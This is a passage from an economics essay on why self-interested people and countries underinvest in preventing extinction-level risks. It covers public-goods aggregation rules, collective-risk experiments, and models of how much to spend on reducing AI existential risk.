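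The name "tragedy of the commons" therefore does little to settle what a self-interested person would do. Economists were slow to adopt it. In *Retrospectives*, Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello describe Hardin's essay as enormously influential despite historical and conceptual flaws, but they found that few economists engaged with it in its first decade. The commenters who objected to the label had a reasonable point about rivalry, but it does not affect Krueger's conclusion, which requires only that the benefit fall mostly on others.

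### When better odds change the decision

What the payoff is made of matters as soon as the situation changes. The person in the extinction case would work for her own sake if her chance of being pivotal rose above 0.5%. That is five million times the chance in the example, so hardly anyone could reach it by spending an ordinary year on the problem. But better odds would not persuade the herder, however much they improved, as long as he has 99 others to share with.

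Few people have a one in 200 chance of preventing extinction, but the required chance is lower when the effort requires less sacrifice. Suppose a technician notices that an air filter in a high-security laboratory is failing. Reporting it takes an hour, which she values at $50. If there is a one in 100,000 chance that her report prevents a pandemic that would kill everyone, her expected gain is $100, and she should report it even if she cares about nobody else. One commenter recommended telling people that reducing existential risk is in their own interest even if nobody else does it. This would be true for the technician, but not for the person who gives up $50,000 for a one in a billion chance.

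A larger personal stake also lowers the required chance. Another commenter suggested that a selfish person who expects to live for an extremely long time after a technological breakthrough might prefer reducing existential risk to present pleasures. If survival were worth $10 billion to her, a chance above one in 200,000 would justify the $50,000. At one in a billion, her expected gain would be only $10, so she would need both better odds and a very large stake.

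Overconfidence could offset some of the shortfall in effort on extinction risk. A person who wrongly believes that her work has a 1% chance of preventing extinction expects a gain of $100,000 and will do it out of self-interest. Overconfidence doesn't reduce overgrazing, because a herder would keep his extra animal even if he were certain that giving it up would save the grass.

### How attitudes to risk change the decision

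So far each outcome has counted in proportion to its probability, which leaves out how some people care about risk. Under risk-weighted utility theories, a person may give the worse outcomes more or less weight than their probabilities. The Effective Altruism Forum post *longtermism risk and extinction* brought these theories into a debate about preventing extinction.

A simple version replaces the probability p with a weight r(p), which lies between zero and one and rises with p. The extinction worker's payoff becomes r(p)·v − c, so she works if the weight is above 0.005. Someone drawn to long shots might use the square root of the probability. A one in a billion chance then has a weight of about 0.00003, which makes the work worth $316 to her, still much less than it costs. With the fourth root, the weight is about 0.0056 and the work is worth about $56,000, so she does it. The herder's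 payoff is $500·r(p) − $1,000, which is at most −$500 whatever function he uses.

Whether cautious people will do less against extinction depends on what they are cautious about. The calculation above applies the weights to the difference that the worker makes. Someone who dislikes risk in this sense hates giving up a year for nothing. If she squares the probability, the value of the work falls from one cent to a hundred-billionth of a dollar.

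She could instead apply the weights to her chance of staying alive. Suppose this chance is 90% without her work and one billionth higher with it. Squaring both probabilities and taking the difference makes the work worth 1.8 cents to her, nearly twice what it is worth to a risk-neutral person. The work therefore becomes more attractive if she is cautious about survival, but less attractive if she is cautious about wasted effort. Neither kind of caution would change her decision in this example, because the work costs $50,000.

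Regret can have a similar effect without any special weights. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post discussed Sheila, a birdwatcher choosing between the nature reserves Leighton Moss and Shapwick Heath. If she went to Leighton Moss and saw no birds, she would regret not going to Shapwick Heath. If that regret is strong enough, going to Shapwick Heath maximises her expected utility in the ordinary sense, because the regret is one of her payoffs.

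For a self-interested person, regret counts mostly against working to prevent extinction. She will almost certainly never be pivotal, so she may regret the lost year. If she keeps her job and humanity dies out, she won't be alive to regret it. The herder, however, would live to see the bare pasture. If he would pay more than $500 to avoid having helped ruin it, he will hold back when he is sure that restraint works. His regret has then raised v above c, so the original example no longer describes him.

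### How the remedies differ

The two people lose for different reasons, so different measures are needed to change their minds. One commenter in *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* noted the most familiar answer to overgrazing, which is to give the pasture an owner or curator who limits its use, often by charging for entry. An extra animal brings the herder $1,000 and costs him $500 in lost grass, so any fee above $500 will deter him from adding it. Nobody can own humanity's survival and charge for admission to it, but an authority could charge for risky activities, as it could for grazing.

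The same commenter pointed out that the lack of a price also makes it hard to know how much safety to buy. A pasture owner learns how much herders value the grass from what they will pay for it. Voluntary contributions to a lighthouse show only the minimum it is worth to the people who give. Voluntary spending on existential safety is likewise a poor guide to the social optimum, since the extinction worker would contribute at most one cent for something worth $80 million to everyone combined.

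Compensation differs in size and timing. A payment of just over $500 is enough for the herder if his restraint is sure to work, and it could equally come afterwards as a reward for success. The extinction worker needs almost her full $50,000 in advance. A prize paid only on success would have to be about $50 trillion to persuade her, because she has a one in a billion chance of winning it. It would also be very hard to establish whose work had prevented extinction.

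Penalties and charges require some agreement about the danger. One commenter thought existential risk differs most from the usual tragedy of the commons in this respect. In the usual case, everyone agrees that the situation is bad and can therefore accept a penalty on those who make it worse. But people disagree about which existential risks are real, and those who see no danger will not vote for a penalty. Another commenter doubted that this disagreement is independent of people's interests. When the dangers of smoking were in dispute, smokers and tobacco company employees were much less likely than others to believe in them. People who profit from a risky activity may similarly underestimate its danger, and so hold back even less than their true private optimum requires.

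## How separate contributions combine

In the hundred-country model, safety depends on total spending, so a dollar buys the same amount of safety whichever country pays it. That assumption is reasonable for vaccine research, where many laboratories can each supply part of the answer, but wrong for a quarantine, which one open border can defeat, and for asteroid deflection, where one successful mission is enough. Whether self-interested countries fall short of the social optimum depends partly on which of these cases they face.

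In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of individual contributions, and he described two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much of the public good as the smallest contributor provides. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets as much as the largest contributor provides, and the smaller contributions add nothing.

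As before, a hundred countries each value survival at $10 trillion and face a 10% risk, and every $69 billion of effective spending halves the risk. The rules compared here differ only in which spending counts as effective.

### The weakest effort

Imagine that each country keeps samples of the same lethal virus, and that terrorists will try to steal it wherever security is poorest. The risk then depends on the smallest amount that any country spends on security. Hirshleifer (1985) writes this rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what country i contributes and X is what everyone gets. Each country wants to keep the sum of its expected loss and its own spending as low as possible:

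v · d · exp(−aX) + xᵢ

A country gains nothing by spending more than the lowest spender, so no country does. If all countries spend the same amount, one that cuts its budget by a dollar makes every country less safe, including itself. Below $230 billion, the safety it would lose is worth more to it than the dollar it would save, so it doesn't cut its budget. Every common spending level from zero to $230 billion is therefore an equilibrium.

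The social optimum is the highest of these levels. Raising everyone's protection by one step now costs each of a hundred countries a dollar, and each gets the full benefit. Total cost and total benefit are both a hundred times a single country's, so the condition for the social optimum is the same as the private one. At $230 billion each, a country's spending and expected loss total $330 billion. If nobody spends anything, each country has an expected loss of $1 trillion, but a country that acted alone would waste its money. Countries stay at zero here because they doubt that the others will contribute, and each would do its part if it expected everyone else to.

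The shortfall returns when stakes are unequal. If one country has only $2 trillion at stake, it will spend at most $69 billion, so no other country will spend more either, and the risk stays at 5%. At the social optimum, each country would spend about $229 billion and the risk would be 1%. The country with less at stake would have to spend another $160 billion to gain $80 billion. The other 99 could cover the $80 billion gap for less than $1 billion each, and each would still come out about $238 billion ahead. A self-interested country therefore has good reason to pay for safety wherever it is lowest.

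Countries also need to know enough about one another. In Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function*, each participant knows only its own costs. There are several equilibria, and even the best is inefficient. A participant that suspects another's costs are high expects part of its own effort to be wasted. Such doubts grow quickly with the size of the group. If each of a hundred countries independently has a 1% chance of doing nothing, the chance that at least one does nothing is 63%.

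Few real dangers follow the weakest-link rule exactly. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as extremes with milder cases in between. In a "weaker-link" case, a low contribution does disproportionate damage, but others can partly make up for it. For example, neighbouring countries can screen travellers from a country that has no disease surveillance. If no country randomises its choice, there is only one equilibrium, so countries can't move from a bad equilibrium to a good one just by trusting one another, as they can under the weakest-link rule.

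The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), sorts global public goods along similar lines. Some need a single best effort, which one state or a few can supply. Some depend on the combined efforts of all states. Others, such as disease eradication, are weakest-link goods, which depend on the states that contribute least. In *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a commentary in Resources on the 2007 climate talks in Bali, he writes that smallpox killed over a million people a year when the campaign against it began, nearly all of them in poor countries. Rich countries also gained from eradication, because they could stop using a costly and dangerous vaccine.

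The last endemic case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. Barrett writes that the disease would still exist if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated the people around him. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and he thought eradication would probably have been impossible by the time he wrote. The hundred-country model leaves out countries without a functioning government. Such a country may do nothing however much its people have at stake, and paying it may not help.

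Limiting climate change depends on countries' combined efforts. Barrett compares it with disease eradication to show how much the rule for combining contributions matters. A country wants to help eradicate a disease if all the others do, but it would rather not cut its emissions even if all the others have cut theirs.

### The best single effort

Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution has any effect. If one country spends $230 billion, another country's spending would have no effect until it exceeded that amount, so the others spend nothing. The country that pays has no reason to spend more, because another dollar would return less than a dollar to it. There are a hundred such equilibria, one for each country that might pay. At the social optimum, one country would spend $691 billion, so the shortfall is $461 billion, the same as when contributions add up.

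Free-riding is nevertheless more extensive under the best-shot rule, since 99 of the 100 countries must leave the work to one. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free-riding to be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule. Their experiments, in which players contributed in turn, strongly confirmed this. But the number of free riders is a poor guide to the size of the shortfall, because under the best-shot rule a second effort is wasted, so the 99 should contribute nothing even at the social optimum.

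The shortfall disappears when the only choice is between a complete defence and none, and the defence is cheap enough, as with Bob and Sally's cheaper radio station. A spacecraft that removed the whole 10% risk would be worth up to $1 trillion to any one country, so one of them would build it if it cost $200 billion. If it cost $2 trillion, no country would build it alone, although it would be worth fifty times that price to the world.

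Barrett's example of a single best effort is deflecting a massive asteroid that astronomers expect to hit the Earth in 25 years, almost certainly causing human extinction. He is confident that somebody would pay for this. A single country would find it in its own interest, so the only real constraint would be whether engineers could do it.

Much of this confidence depends on the impact being certain. A country with $10 trillion at stake would pay up to that amount to prevent a certain collision. But if no such asteroid has been found, and the chance that one arrives this century is one in 10,000, a system that detects and deflects it is worth $1 billion to each country and $100 billion to the world. If the system costs $10 billion, no country would build it alone.

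Smaller asteroids give a single country even less reason to act. Barrett told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that medium-size asteroids are the much bigger risk because they are more common. One about 20 metres across exploded over Russia in 2013, damaging thousands of buildings and injuring as many as 1,500 people. An asteroid of this size doesn't threaten extinction and harms only the region it hits, so each country's expected share of the total damage is small.

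### The volunteer's dilemma

Even if a task is worth any one person's effort, each person may prefer that someone else do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose that n technicians, rather than one, have noticed the laboratory's failing air filter. Whoever reports it loses c, and one report is enough to give everyone a benefit b, which is larger than c. None of them can see what the others do.

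A technician does best to report the filter only if nobody else will. Exactly one technician reporting it is both an equilibrium and the social optimum, but identical technicians who cannot talk to each other have no way of choosing which one. The alternative is an equilibrium in which each reports with the same probability.

Let q be the probability that any one technician keeps quiet. If she reports the filter, she gets b − c for certain. If she keeps quiet, she gets b unless the other n − 1 all keep quiet too, which is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average. She leaves her choice to chance only if both options are equally good for her:

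b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The filter goes unreported if all n keep quiet, and the probability of that is qⁿ, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If c is a tenth of b and there are two technicians, each keeps quiet 10% of the time, so the chance that nobody reports the filter is 1%. With a hundred technicians, each keeps quiet 97.7% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports it rises to 9.8%.

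Adding potential rescuers makes rescue less likely because each one becomes less likely to act. A technician is indifferent between reporting and staying silent only if the chance that all the others fail to report is exactly c/b, or 10%, however many others there are. With one other technician, the first technician's own 90% chance of reporting cuts the chance that nobody reports from 10% to 1%. With 99 others, each technician has only a 2.3% chance of reporting, so the hundredth lowers the chance that nobody reports only from 10% to about 9.8%.

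The technicians gain nothing by waiting for one another, because each one's expected payoff is b − c, the same as if she always reported the filter herself. The social optimum is better, even if they can't choose one person to report and can only agree on a common probability. To maximise their combined payoff, each of the hundred would report with a probability of 6.7%, and the filter would go unreported only 0.09% of the time. When each technician instead acts in her own interest, the filter is about 105 times as likely to go unreported.

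Experiments support only part of the prediction. People in larger groups volunteer less often, but there is little evidence that larger groups fail more often. *Let George Do It*, which presents the same equilibrium, adds that it is easy to find large groups that have overcome the problem. People can often talk to or watch one another, which the calculation excludes. For example, a country could spend years watching whether anyone else was building a spacecraft to deflect Barrett's asteroid, and start building its own if no one was.

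### A threshold that the total must reach

Contributions may also add up but have no effect until their total reaches some minimum. A vaccination campaign, for example, may have to reach a certain share of the population before an outbreak dies out. In the hundred-country example, suppose that spending a total of $10 trillion removes the whole 10% risk and spending any less removes none of it.

If 99 countries have each paid $100 billion, the last can avoid an expected loss of $1 trillion by paying $100 billion, so it pays. An equal split is therefore an equilibrium, every contribution in it is pivotal, and the total is socially optimal. But if nobody else pays, $100 billion achieves nothing, so it is also an equilibrium for everyone to pay nothing. (That second equilibrium would vanish if the total cost were below $1 trillion, because a single country would then pay all of it.)

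| How contributions combine | What self-interested countries do | Social optimum | Can the two coincide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Spend $230 billion in total | $691 billion in total | No |
| Weakest effort | Each spend the same amount, anywhere from zero to $230 billion | $230 billion each | Yes, if each trusts the others |
| Best single effort | One spends $230 billion | One spends $691 billion | Only for an all-or-nothing project that one country can afford |
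| Known threshold of $10 trillion | Spend nothing, or $10 trillion in total | $10 trillion in total | Yes, if each trusts the others |

Uncertainty about where the threshold lies may eliminate the good equilibrium. If the threshold could be anywhere between $5 trillion and $15 trillion, each extra dollar within that range has a one in 10 trillion chance of being the one that reaches it. That chance is worth 10 cents to the country that pays the dollar and $10 to the world. Self-interested countries then pay nothing, although the world would benefit from paying the full $15 trillion to be safe. The good equilibrium remains only if the range is narrower than one contributor's expected loss, which is $1 trillion here.

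Risk can fall as contributions rise in ways other than a sharp threshold or a smooth exponential curve. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) developed a method for any falling curve and found that the curve's form strongly affects whether a cooperative outcome is feasible. A group that does not know the form of its curve may therefore not know which of these problems it has.

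### Threshold experiments

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people contribute enough to reach a known threshold. Each of six players received €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they lost those savings with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game. The money that groups successfully collected paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

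A player who contributes a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. One who gives nothing in a group that fails can expect to keep €4 when the probability of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Players who care only about their own group's money should therefore reach the target at 90% and ignore it at 10%, while at 50% it makes no difference. Most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even at 90%. The failures at 90% are a true shortfall, whereas a group that missed the target at 10% did what was best for its members.

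*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% version and added one in which players started with between €20 and €60. It found that unequal wealth led to an unjust division of effort.

*Risk of collective failure* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) gives a theoretical reason why the size of the risk matters. In its model, the more successful type of behaviour spreads through a population. Cooperators disappear if there is no risk of collective loss, however many there are at the start, but when there is a risk, cooperation can last, though only once the share of cooperators has passed a minimum. A higher risk makes it easier to coordinate and keeps more people cooperating afterwards.

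Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg reported in 2012 that uncertainty about a threshold weakens cooperation, and they later ran an experiment to measure how much uncertainty it takes. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the later experiment's design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each member of a group of ten could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member, and if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Players first announced non-binding targets and pledges, then chose once how many chips to buy.

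With a known threshold of 150 chips, 80% of groups avoided the loss. The table gives the results for the uncertain thresholds and the value of an additional chip within the range, which follows from the rules of the game.

| The threshold lay between | Expected return on one more chip to its buyer | To the whole group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 and 155 | about €1.55 | about €15.50 | 40% |
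| 140 and 160 | about €0.80 | about €8.00 | 0% |
| 135 and 165 | about €0.55 | about €5.50 | 0% |
| 100 and 200 | about €0.20 | about €2.00 | 0% |

To get beyond 100 chips, a group had to buy expensive ones. An expensive chip was worth its €1 price to the group in every row, but it was worth that much to its buyer only in the first row. Buying one is no longer in a player's own interest once the range is wider than about 16 chips, and cooperation collapsed somewhere between widths of 10 and 20. This closely matches the theory, although each condition had only ten groups, so the 40% represents four groups.

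The widest range also illustrates how rational players can guarantee a catastrophe they would all prefer to avoid, a possibility Barrett (2016) examines in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*. Ten players would end up with €30 each if they bought every chip. If all of them followed their own interest, they would buy none, lose the €15 for certain and end up with €16 each.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested 240 people at the University of Western Australia, in groups of six, with a game much like that of Milinski and colleagues. Each player received $40, and a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Nine in ten groups reached the threshold when players knew it was $120, but just three in ten contributed at least that much when players knew only that it lay between $0 and $240.

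Most of these failures were not due to free-riding. When the threshold could be as high as $240, a group can guarantee success only by contributing all its money. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that the group's expected earnings are highest at a total contribution of $106.67, which gives only a 44% chance of success. The groups gave $101.40 on average, close to that optimum and about nine times the $11.42 that theory predicts for self-interested players. The failure rate is therefore a poor measure of the shortfall, since even perfectly cooperative groups would have failed more than half the time.

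Two further sets of groups received an unexpected warning halfway through the game. After a precise warning, which placed the threshold between $108 and $132, 70% of groups contributed at least $120. After a vaguer warning, which placed it between $84 and $156, 40% did. The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with ten groups per version, the rise in the success rate from 30% to 70% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups given the precise warning reached $132, which would have guaranteed their safety, although this would have cost each player just $22.

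Talking can also help when players know the threshold. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, which the 2025 article recounts, a computer made three players contribute the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. Afterwards, the players who had kept their money still contributed much less than the others. When players could announce how much they intended to give by the end, groups succeeded far more often, because the richer players promised to make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them. According to *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, talking helped well-meaning players persevere after a poor start but did not change how genuine free riders behaved.

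### Leaving something for later groups

In all these games the people who contribute also share the benefit. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues used a game in which restraint benefits only later players. Each generation is five people who share a pool of 100 units, and each person may take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills for the next generation; otherwise all later generations get nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another follows.

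A selfish player should take 20. If all five players decide together for their own sake, they should also take 20 each, because refilling the pool doesn't benefit them. This is the second sense of selfishness described at the start.

Most players were not selfish, and 68% took no more than their fair share of 10. Yet only four of the 18 pools due to have a second generation survived the first, and none lasted until the fourth. Under the rule for combining decisions, almost any single player who took too much could deprive later generations of the pool. If 68% of people take 10 and the rest take 20, a random group of five has only about a 15% chance of containing nobody who takes too much.

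The experimenters then changed the rule so that each player voted on an amount and all five received the median (middle) vote. All 20 pools now survived in every generation. If the share of moderate players had stayed at 68%, a randomly chosen group would have had an 81% chance of containing the three it needed for a majority. The share rose to 88%, which raises that chance to almost 99%. Hauser and colleagues attribute the rise to people who are willing to hold back but do not want to be the only ones.

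The vote had to bind all five players, and it mostly failed when it bound only three. In simulations that recombined players' actual decisions, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% under the full one. Even a fully binding vote only enforces the majority's choice, and five selfish players would have voted to empty the pool.

Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the experiment online with 415 participants and a stricter limit of 40 units. Voting again preserved the pools, even when players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50. Without a vote, pools often ran out whether or not players knew the limit. Uncertainty about the limit had only small effects, some not statistically significant, perhaps because cooperation without a vote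 was already too low to fall much further.

Other measures have worked less completely. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) let members of a generation punish one another. Without punishment, groups rarely provided enough for their successors, and punishment only partly solved the problem. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* reports an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues in which one member of a three-person group represented people not yet born. Groups with a representative left more for later generations.

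### From a few dollars to extinction

These experiments are most useful for comparing rules. Players drawn from the same pool, with the same money to lose, behaved differently when the experimenters changed only the threshold or added a vote, so the change probably caused the difference. The absolute percentages are much harder to apply outside the experiments. In the study by Balmford and colleagues, a participant could lose at most a $1 bonus. They cite earlier work in which the size of the stakes made little difference, but one of those studies compared games for nothing with games for $1. That comparison doesn't show whether someone who leaves ten units in a pool would also give up a year's salary.

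The threshold games also make each player unusually important. One of six players can supply a third of the €120 by contributing everything, and each can see the running total. This is roughly the position of one great power among a few, which is very different from that of one citizen among eight billion.

Governments, however, act on behalf of their citizens. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), elected representatives played the collective-risk game for their groups, who could vote them out after each round. Players favoured representatives who pressed the other side into cooperating. Balmford and colleagues cite this as a case in which a democratic institution backfired by lowering overall cooperation, so the success of direct voting in the laboratory may not extend to negotiations between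 elected governments.

Laboratory experiments can't reproduce an existential loss, because players who fail still go home with their attendance fee. Fear of such a loss might make people contribute more than the players did, while doubts about whether the danger is real might make them contribute less. We can't tell from games played for money which effect is stronger.

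## How large the private stake is

Players in an experiment can lose only a few dollars, so economists who want to estimate the monetary value of survival start from what people pay to avoid ordinary dangers. We can then estimate separately how much more all living people have at stake than one actor does, and how much more all generations have at stake than the living do.

The private stake is usually calculated from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. Economists infer it from surveys and from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. It suits this purpose because it measures what a person's own survival is worth to her.

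### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones begins by noting that Americans gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think advanced AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than annual GDP per person.

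Jones then turns this estimate into a choice. People divide their income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period of about ten years, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. They choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

where u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of their lives if they survive, and β reduces that value because it comes later. At the best level of spending,

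u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

The left side is the satisfaction that one more dollar of consumption would bring. The right side is the amount by which one more dollar of safety lowers the risk, multiplied by what the future is worth. For the risk itself, Jones uses the exponential formula of the hundred-country model, but adds a part that no spending can remove:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · exp(−αNx)

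Here δ₀ is the initial risk, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, N is the number of people who each spend x, and α measures how effective the spending is.

In the baseline case, the initial risk is 1%, spending can remove half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. A 40-year-old will have lived ten of her remaining 40 years by the time the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value to $7.5 million and discounts it by 1% a year. That leaves about 120 years of consumption. Removing all the removable risk is therefore worth 0.5% of 120 years, or 60% of one year's GDP.

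| Case | Best share of GDP to spend | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| People also count one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

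Because all of these inputs are uncertain, Jones also solved the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including initial risks between zero and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly runs where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he raised the highest possible risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Andrew Leigh calls 8% Jones's baseline, but it is the average across the runs. That average is not the best choice for a government that doesn't know which run describes the world, because it has to pick one level of spending for all of them.

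In the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even with no weight on future generations. In the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year. He told Gilson (2026), a writer at Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

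### For whom the selfish agent chooses

Jones calls his baseline selfish because it gives no weight to future generations, but it still models all living people deciding together. The risk in his formula depends on Nx, and an agent who raises x in this model raises it for all N people. Someone deciding alone would take the others' spending as given. Jones measures population in units that make N equal to 1, which makes the model easier to solve but also makes it easy to miss the difference between one person and everybody.

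The difference is easy to calculate from his parameters, although he does not do so himself. Before anyone has spent anything, the exponential formula multiplies each unit of spending by about 6.9, the removable risk is 0.5%, and the future is worth about 122 years of consumption. The product of the three is 4.2, so the first dollar returns $4.20 to everyone together. (Jones rounds this return to 3.)

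A bloc that acts while everyone else spends nothing receives only its share of the $4.20, so it must make up about 24% of the whole to break even on the first dollar. A smaller bloc does best for itself by spending nothing. A bloc that makes up half of the whole would spend about 13% of its income, or less than 7% of total income. This would eliminate 37% of the removable risk, compared with 67% if everyone took part.

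If the whole is the world and the value of a life rises in proportion to income, the United States is close to the threshold, since it produces roughly a quarter of world output, and almost every other country is far below it. If the whole is the American population, a single American gets back about one hundred-millionth of a dollar in safety for each dollar she spends, so she would have to spend some $800,000 to get one cent's worth.

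These returns follow from the model as Jones wrote it, but the model appears to understate the cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 years' GDP on Jones's own valuation. Even removing all the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 years' GDP. The discrepancy arises because the formula accumulates the effect of spending over ten years but counts the lost consumption as if it lasted one year.

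If we count the sacrifice in all ten years, every return is a tenth as large. The first dollar then returns 42 cents to everyone combined, and the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero.

| Initial risk | Return on the first dollar, as the model is written | Smallest bloc that would spend | Return with ten years of costs | Smallest bloc that would spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.20 | 24% of the whole | 42 cents | None |
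| 5% | $21 | 5% | $2.10 | 47% |
| 10% | $42 | 2.4% | $4.20 | 24% |

If the risk is 10%, ten times what Jones assumes, the best share is again 15.8% of GDP with all ten years of costs counted. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The correction matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to spend 1% of GDP, but not to an individual American, whose private optimum is zero in every row.

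### What one government would gain

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley do a similar calculation for a single government. They consider events that kill at least five billion people, including some that humanity would recover from. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance that nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI will cause such an event at about 1.85% over a decade. An American's risk of dying in one is then about 1%, roughly ten times her risk of dying in a car accident.

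They propose that the US government fund measures including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At the lowest official value of $7 million per life, and with a steep discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit to Americans is $646 billion. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Under less cautious assumptions, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

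The measures cost each of 330 million Americans about $1,200 and are worth about $2,000 to each, so a purely self-interested American would vote for a tax to fund them. If she paid her $1,200 voluntarily and nobody else did, the benefit to her would be worth less than a thousandth of a cent, assuming that her money bought a proportionate share of the protection. A government that can tax its citizens can therefore close most of the gap between the effort that is optimal for one American and the effort that is optimal for all living Americans.

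One country's stake is still smaller than the world's. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that also lowers the risk by 0.1 points but costs $1 trillion. On their cautious figures, Americans would get only 65 cents of benefit for each dollar spent, so the United States would not fund it alone. But the measure would save about five million lives worldwide on average. Even if we valued lives elsewhere at a tenth of the American figure, it would be worth about $2.4 trillion to the world, and a coalition of countries could profitably share the cost.

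### How effective the spending would be

Jones's estimate of how much spending would reduce the risk is far lower than Shulman and Thornley's. With American GDP at $31 trillion, Jones's formula implies that $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction of at least 0.1 points, more than twenty times as much, though their measures also address pandemics and nuclear war. Both figures rest on judgment rather than measurement. Jones picks a midpoint and varies it. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and argue that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

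Spending could also do harm. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) objected that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, and worried about what $100 billion a year would do in such a field. Jones excludes this possibility by assuming that spending always lowers the risk. If it raised the risk instead, people would not be spending too little, though they might still exercise too little restraint.

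In his slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari also questions the risk estimates. He lists biases that could distort the survey of AI researchers, such as overconfidence and sensitivity to the wording of questions, and quotes critics who think its organisers framed it around existential risk. But he also considers a decision-maker who dislikes not knowing the probability, and who would spend more when the estimates are unreliable because they plan for the highest plausible one.

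Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of every individual. It is for a purely self-interested person, who loses her own life either way, but for everyone together the loss might be greater than the sum of the individual deaths. An existential catastrophe might also leave people alive but permanently without power over their future, and the value of a statistical life doesn't measure what they would pay to avoid that.

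### Evidence from asteroid defence

Covid-19 spending is a poor guide to what countries will pay for protection that everyone shares. The economist Judith Chevalier points out in *Existential AI risk* (2025) that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that governments could give the vaccines they bought to their own citizens first. She considers asteroid defence a closer comparison, because a country that deflects a large asteroid protects everyone.

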